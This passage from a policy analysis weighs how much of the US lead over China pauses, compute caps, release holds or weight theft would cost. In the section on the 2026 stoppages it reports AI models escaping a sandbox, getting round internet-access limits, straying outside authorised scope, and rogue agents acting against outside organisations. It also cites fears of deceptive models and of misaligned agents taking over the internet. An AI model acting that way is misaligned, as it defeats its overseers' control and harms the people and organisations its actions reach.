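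An estimate of a single three-month loss is probably too low even for a one-time cut, because a company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and finds fewer improvements. Two rules of thumb allow for this. Parrack's estimate implies that research speed rises with the square root of compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A cap that cut capabilities research from 64 to 15 per cent of compute, a 4.3-fold reduction, would slow a company to 48 per cent of its former research speed by the first rule and 36 per cent by the second. The second rule, however, describes a later stage of AI research than companies had reached in 2026.

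The table applies the formula to these speeds for a one-year restriction. It also includes Parrack's proposal that American companies set their research compute at, say, twice China's. A leading company that cut its compute from 3.5 times its Chinese rival's to twice would keep 76 per cent of its speed.

| Restriction for one year | US speed, share of full pace | Months of lead lost if China's rate is 1 | If it is 0.75 | If it is 0.5 |
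|---|---|---|---|---|
| research compute at twice the Chinese rival's | 76% | 2.9 | 0 | gains 3.1 |
| 15% cap, square-root rule | 48% | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 15% cap, AI Futures Project rule | 36% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| full pause | 0% | 12 | 9 | 6 |

Parrack expects the United States to widen its lead while using only twice as much compute as China for research. The last column shows this case, in which China advances at about half the full American pace. At a rate of 1, roughly what China has managed since 2024 with the help of drafting, the United States would lose about three months of lead a year under his proposal.

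As in a full pause, China's rate would probably fall as its companies ran out of better models to copy. The AI Futures Project's August estimates fit the last column best. The group put the raw lead at four to eight months and thought China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted, which implies an average rate between a third and two-thirds. It concluded that pacing by the United States alone could gain at most about a year.

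A 15 per cent cap could thus use up anything from almost none of a seven-month lead to all of it in the first year, depending more on China than on the cap. In the second year, the loss would stay at about 6.5 months of American progress by ChinaTalk's reasoning, which treats it as a one-time loss, but would reach 12 to 15 months under the two speed rules.

Setting US research at a multiple of China's requires knowing how much compute China uses, and ChinaTalk considers its estimate of the Chinese total accurate only to within a factor of ten. If a Chinese company had twice as many chips as Washington believed, a planned ratio of two to one would be parity.

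### Limits that apply only at a threshold

Some proposals would give up none of the lead until a model became dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to define in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks. The government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research only past that threshold. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

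Amodei also favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security. In a common version, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it cannot. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make such a case for a dangerous model, and that commercial pressure would push auditors to approve models anyway. The number of months lost is unpredictable for the same reason, since lenient auditors would not shorten the lead at all, while strict ones could bring about a full pause whose length nobody had chosen.

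### Longer holds before public release

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies test finished models for longer before releasing them, without restricting development. It thinks US regulation is heading in this direction. Such a rule would delay only the public frontier, so it is not pacing. Anthropic has already paused the general release of new frontier models, and Tech Trenches reports that some of them are on hold until the software that detects misuse improves.

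Chinese companies can query American models only once they are on sale. If learning from those models gains Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to stay about the same, or perhaps widen.

The starting lead is nine months, seven measured from public releases and two from models that US companies keep in-house. An extra six months would raise the holding time to eight months.

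If Chinese companies didn't need the newer models and kept their pace, they would still be nine months behind the true frontier, but only one month behind the best model on sale. If they depended on those models completely, their lag behind the true frontier would grow towards the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk expects without drafting, and they would be five or six months behind the best model on sale. In both cases the published lag would shrink from seven months to between one and six, although the true lead would not shrink, and newspapers would probably report that China was catching up.

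A hold protects the lead only while the models stay secret. A spy who copied the weights of an unreleased model would gain up to eight months. A longer hold would make the theft more valuable and would also cost the companies money they could have spent on chips. ChinaTalk expects the companies to lose revenue but doubts that all the lost customers would go to Chinese rivals.

Companies could still use a held model for their own research, so a hold alone would not slow self-improvement. Adding a waiting period would slow it, and the combination would also stop Chinese companies from using a model before its maker could.

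### The stoppages of 2026

American companies stopped some of their work several times in 2026, and these cases give a rough check on the estimates. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models close to deployment and lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls the decision expensive. The pause did not hold up GPT-6 Astra, which was ready and began to reach customers on 3 September, so any delay affected later models.

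The September pause was broader. After an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, and gave no end date. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

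By 26 November OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*. If Astra 6.2 is at least as capable as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited at most eight weeks longer. The decision may have delayed frontier development by less, because OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to sell it.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It gave no figure for the time lost. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but those models may have been far along before the pause, so the dates are weak evidence that the pause caused no delay.

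Amodei has roughly estimated the effect of only one delay. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That lead was over competitors, the nearest of which are American, so a delay can hurt one company badly without changing the US lead over China.

Parrack puts OpenAI's total loss at "weeks to months", counting failed training runs along with the pauses and the cancelled release. He uses this loss to argue for pacing, because a company that moved more steadily might avoid such emergencies. In OpenAI's case, rogue agents had forced it to notify more than 100 organisations of their activity. A company that loses six weeks a year to emergencies is already running at 88 per cent of full speed, so a deliberate slowdown of 10 per cent that prevented them all would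 not reduce its overall pace. It is unclear whether a modest slowdown would prevent them, and OpenAI's August pause did not prevent the incident in September.

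## What a lead of some months is worth, now and later

A one-month lead represents more progress when US research moves faster, so how much a pause would give up depends on when it starts. If AI systems speed up research in American companies but not in Chinese ones, a pause that began after the speed-up would start from a larger lead.

### The same lag, a larger gap

Suppose the best Chinese company is seven months behind on 1 January 2027. For the next six months, US companies advance at four times the old pace, while the Chinese company keeps the old pace. By 1 July, the US companies have made 24 months of old-pace progress and the Chinese company has made six, so the gap has grown from seven months to 25.

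The calendar lag would not yet reflect this. On 1 July the best Chinese model would match the US frontier of 1 December 2026, still seven months earlier. The lag would start to lengthen only in August, once Chinese models had passed the point where the speed-up began. If both sides kept their speeds until the end of 2027, the lag would be just under 11 months, but the gap would equal 43 months of progress at the old pace.

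At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, seven months of progress is about eight points on the ECI and 25 months is about 29, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

With a 25-month gap, China at its old pace would need 25 months to catch up with a frozen frontier, instead of seven. That would seem a strong reason to start a pause later if China gained nothing from the speed-up, but Chinese companies can buy access to American models and use them in their own research. In the table, the pause begins on 1 July 2027, after six months of faster US progress. In the last two columns, Chinese companies gain half of the American speed-up and keep it during the pause.

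| US pace, January to June 2027 | Gap on 1 July if China keeps the old pace, in old-pace months | Months until China draws level | Gap if China gains half the speed-up | Months until China draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.4 times | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 1.9 times | 12.4 | 12.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 4 times | 25 | 25 | 16 | 6.4 |

If Chinese companies gain half the speed-up, waiting six months gives no extra time, because their faster pace cancels out the wider gap. They may well gain less than half, since AI research assistants run on chips, which Chinese companies are short of. Waiting also means the pause would begin with more capable models, which are what its advocates worry about.

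### How much US research has sped up

The fourfold pace is an illustration. The best measurement of the real speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

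The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 its models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

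METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI help accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it. Outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If US companies progress at 1.9 times their pace before October 2025, a seven-month lead is worth about 13 months of progress at the old pace. At 1.4 times, it is worth about ten. Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. Most of the gain on individual tasks evidently did not translate into faster model improvement, so reaching four times the old pace would take much more than another jump in the productivity employees report.

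The public scores show much less acceleration, and Epoch's line for the US frontier has stayed steady. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that with public models alone one could argue the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. METR described three of these. Anthropic finished training the first in July and still had not released it in early November, more than three months later. If Anthropic meant to sell it, that delay is longer than the two months ChinaTalk allows for models held in-house, and the true lead would be more than nine months.

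The small gap between released models casts some doubt on the assumption that China keeps its old pace. If the whole US frontier had moved at 1.9 times the old pace for a year and China had not sped up, the gap would have grown by about 11 months of progress at the old pace. Released models show nothing close to that growth, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about five points behind the best US model on sale. Either much of the American gain is still in-house, or Chinese companies also sped up, perhaps with the help of American models, or both.

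### Forecasts for 2028

The most optimistic forecast of the lead comes from Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on China. *2028*, a policy paper it published in May 2026, suggested that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese access to rented chips abroad, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. If governments did nothing, Anthropic expected Chinese models to be a few months behind and close to parity.

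Anthropic does not derive its estimate of 12 to 24 months, but the estimate can be checked by converting compute into months. The paper cites a study that found stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. At the growth rates used earlier, that ratio gives a lead of about 11 months if algorithms keep spreading as they do now, and 18 months if every new method reaches China as late as the chips do. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the controls work. A 24-month lead would need a ratio of about 25 to 1, with new methods also reaching China as late as the chips. Supply forecasts that assume the controls hold put the rest of the world at about 33 times China's compute by January 2029, so even the upper end is possible, though not by early 2028.

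The November rule on rented chips and the companies' new defences against distillation already cover some of these gaps, but neither has had time to affect the measured lag.

The forecast lead of 12 months or more would allow a much longer pause than the present lead does, which is an argument for building the lead first. But Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. By thezvi's naive extrapolation from METR's figures, fully automatic self-improvement may be less than a year away. If any of them is right, the longer lead would come after the time when a pause would be most useful.

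The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed fictional scenario of how the race might go. In it, the leading Chinese project trails the leading American one by about six months. Chinese spies then steal the weights of an American model, and the lead falls to about two months.

The scenario forecast China's starting lag well. Epoch's average lag is seven months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was between four and a half and six months behind the released US models. Chinese companies got this close in 2026 without stealing model weights, the most important step in the story, since their position is usually attributed to distillation and American chips. The American speed-up seems to be running ahead of the story, as thezvi puts METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. A real theft in 2027 would therefore probably transfer a more capable model than the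 scenario supposed for that date.

### Why theft could erase a lead at once

A model's weights are a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without the training run, the data or the months of research behind it. Distillation takes time and transfers part of a model's ability, whereas a stolen copy is as good as the original from the first day.

If China stole an American model, its lag would equal the time since that model was the best in existence, so stealing the newest one would cut the lag to zero. During a pause, the American developer could not regain the lead by building a better model.

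A theft would matter more if progress had accelerated. In the fourfold example, a theft on 1 July 2027 would move a Chinese company forward in a day by 25 months of progress at the old pace. The company would also gain the AI research assistant that had caused the American speed-up. But it would not gain the chips, so it could run far fewer copies of the assistant. It might also lack the training methods, which the weights alone do not reveal.

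Companies are accepting delays to reduce the risk of weight theft. Anthropic's prospectus says the company delayed its next pretraining run by more than a month to protect against it, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei's second essay says Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If this work makes a theft even slightly less likely, it is worth the two or three days of delay that Lifland models.

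### What a few months buy

Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of what a lead is worth. Anthropic gave selected partners access to it in April 2026. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. A Chinese company first matched the model's approximate ECI in October, about six and a half months after the announcement. During that time, Western defenders could find and repair faults with a tool that Chinese attackers did not have. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

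In conventional warfare, a lead of some months probably matters less, because armies usually take years to absorb new technology. They have to test a system, connect it to secure networks and weapons, buy equipment, train people and change how units fight. A model that is seven months ahead at release may be several generations out of date by the time soldiers rely on it, so the speed of adoption can matter more than the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has a new capability in January 2027 and takes three years to field it. If China gets the same capability seven months later and takes two years, Chinese units will have it in August 2029, five months before American units.

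Anthropic disagrees about the speed, writing that a government could field a new capability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms in "weeks, not years". As evidence of China's readiness, it said that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Weeks is believable for cyberattacks, which are carried out entirely in software, but less so for drones and targeting, where a new model still needs hardware and trained units. However, a force that has already built and tested an AI-coordinated swarm might be able to replace its model quickly, so the delay should shrink as more AI systems enter service.

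Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says China expects its models to trail American ones by one or two years and hopes to win by putting weaker AI into factories, robots and missile systems while the better American AI answers questions in a data centre. He thinks China is relaxed about the gap because it does not really expect superintelligence. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a gap of a year or two could matter more than any advantage in drones.

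### Whether every month counts

US President Donald Trump has rejected calls to slow down, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, Reuters). The fourfold example is the best argument for his position. If AI-assisted research gives the leader a growing advantage, a lead of a few months at the right time could grow to years, and a country that paused just before the speed-up would give up much more than it could measure when it paused.

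Bauschard asks how a marginal lead in models could become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, nobody should assume that the United States will still control it. The second point is harder for Trump to answer, because the conditions that make a month of lead so valuable also make the models hardest to control. Anthropic, which wants a long American lead, also warns against assuming that one side can reach a point where it has won for good.

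David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a softer position than Trump, with whom he is often grouped. He told CBS News in September that if American companies paused all development, China would "race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. A day or so earlier, he had told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and pace the frontier voluntarily, The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports. He opposed new regulation and a full stop, but thought companies should slow down on their own if their unreleased models were dangerous. He also suggested they had a commercial reason to, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to large liability claims. His advice to the two leading companies suggests that he doesn't think every month is decisive.

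### How much could be spent

Amodei would give up part of the lead, which he puts at six to 12 months, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, also reports. His best argument is that a month of research teaches far more now than in 2023, because the models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and attack computers. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers feared, and that trying to solve alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

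The same reasoning could favour waiting, because the models of 2027 will be even more instructive. Amodei could answer that they will also be more dangerous, and that the lead will not help anyone who has already lost control of a model. The larger problem is that a lead of that size cannot provide the extra year or two he hopes for unless China slows down too.

Alexander argues that safety rules would shorten the lead too little to matter. He looked at laws that require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities. He estimated that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion for training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise this to about 1 per cent of the training cost, and he allowed another 1 per cent for future rules.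 A tenfold compute advantage would then shrink to about 9.8-fold. He estimates that a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one or two years, so the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

The calculation is sound for the laws Alexander describes, but it doesn't apply to a pause or to a cap on research compute. Capping research at 15 per cent of a company's compute would remove most of its capabilities research. Alexander recognises the difference and notes that most people who want a pause want China to pause too.

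Parrack argues that the United States can give up the lead because its main advantage is compute. It has about nine times as much as China, which he regards as a lead of several years. Even if Chinese models caught up, American companies and the military could run about nine times as many AI workers, which Parrack thinks would be enough to field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. As AI takes over more of the research, research speed should also depend more directly on compute, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. METR's finding that AI help caused most of Anthropic's speed-up supports this.

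Running more copies of a model does not always make up for lower quality. In the tests on Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which the leading models often did, and running nine copies of it would probably have added little. Parrack's argument is stronger if China has only drawn level than if it leads, and a long pause risks a Chinese lead. The argument also depends on export controls, and he lists their failure among the objections to it.

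### A lead too short for its purpose

Lifland doubts the lead is long enough for the safety work its defenders want to use it for. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with help from AI. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and a lead of seven or nine months would cover only a small fraction of that.

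Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate. A pause would gain some time and show Beijing that Washington was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies should resume research, as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down. He would therefore use the lead to seek an agreement, and not only for safety research.

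Whether this is a good bet depends on what would bring China to an agreement. Anthropic believes that talks go best when the United States has a large lead, since the weaker side then has more reason to bargain. On that view, a pause would weaken the American position in the talks. Lifland expects American restraint to persuade China, which American strength has not done. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and Beijing's hostile reaction to Amodei's first essay suggests the same. In favour of Lifland's view, the White House has already agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Unlike a slowdown, though, a hotline does not require either side to give anything up.

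If Qian is right, even a much longer lead might not persuade Washington to give up any of it. On a recent trip there, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make them more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the worry is mainly psychological. People who see that China trails on benchmarks turn to its electricity, engineers or data for signs that it is about to win. Much of this evidence is weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

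Her evidence for the attitude itself is a handful of conversations. Wanting a larger lead can also be rational. Estimates of the lag can be wrong by several months and a theft could erase the lead overnight, so a cautious official has reason to want a margin. But the official could state the size of that margin, for example by deciding that a pause must end when the lead falls to three months. With a seven-month lead and a catch-up rate of 1, that would allow a four-month pause.
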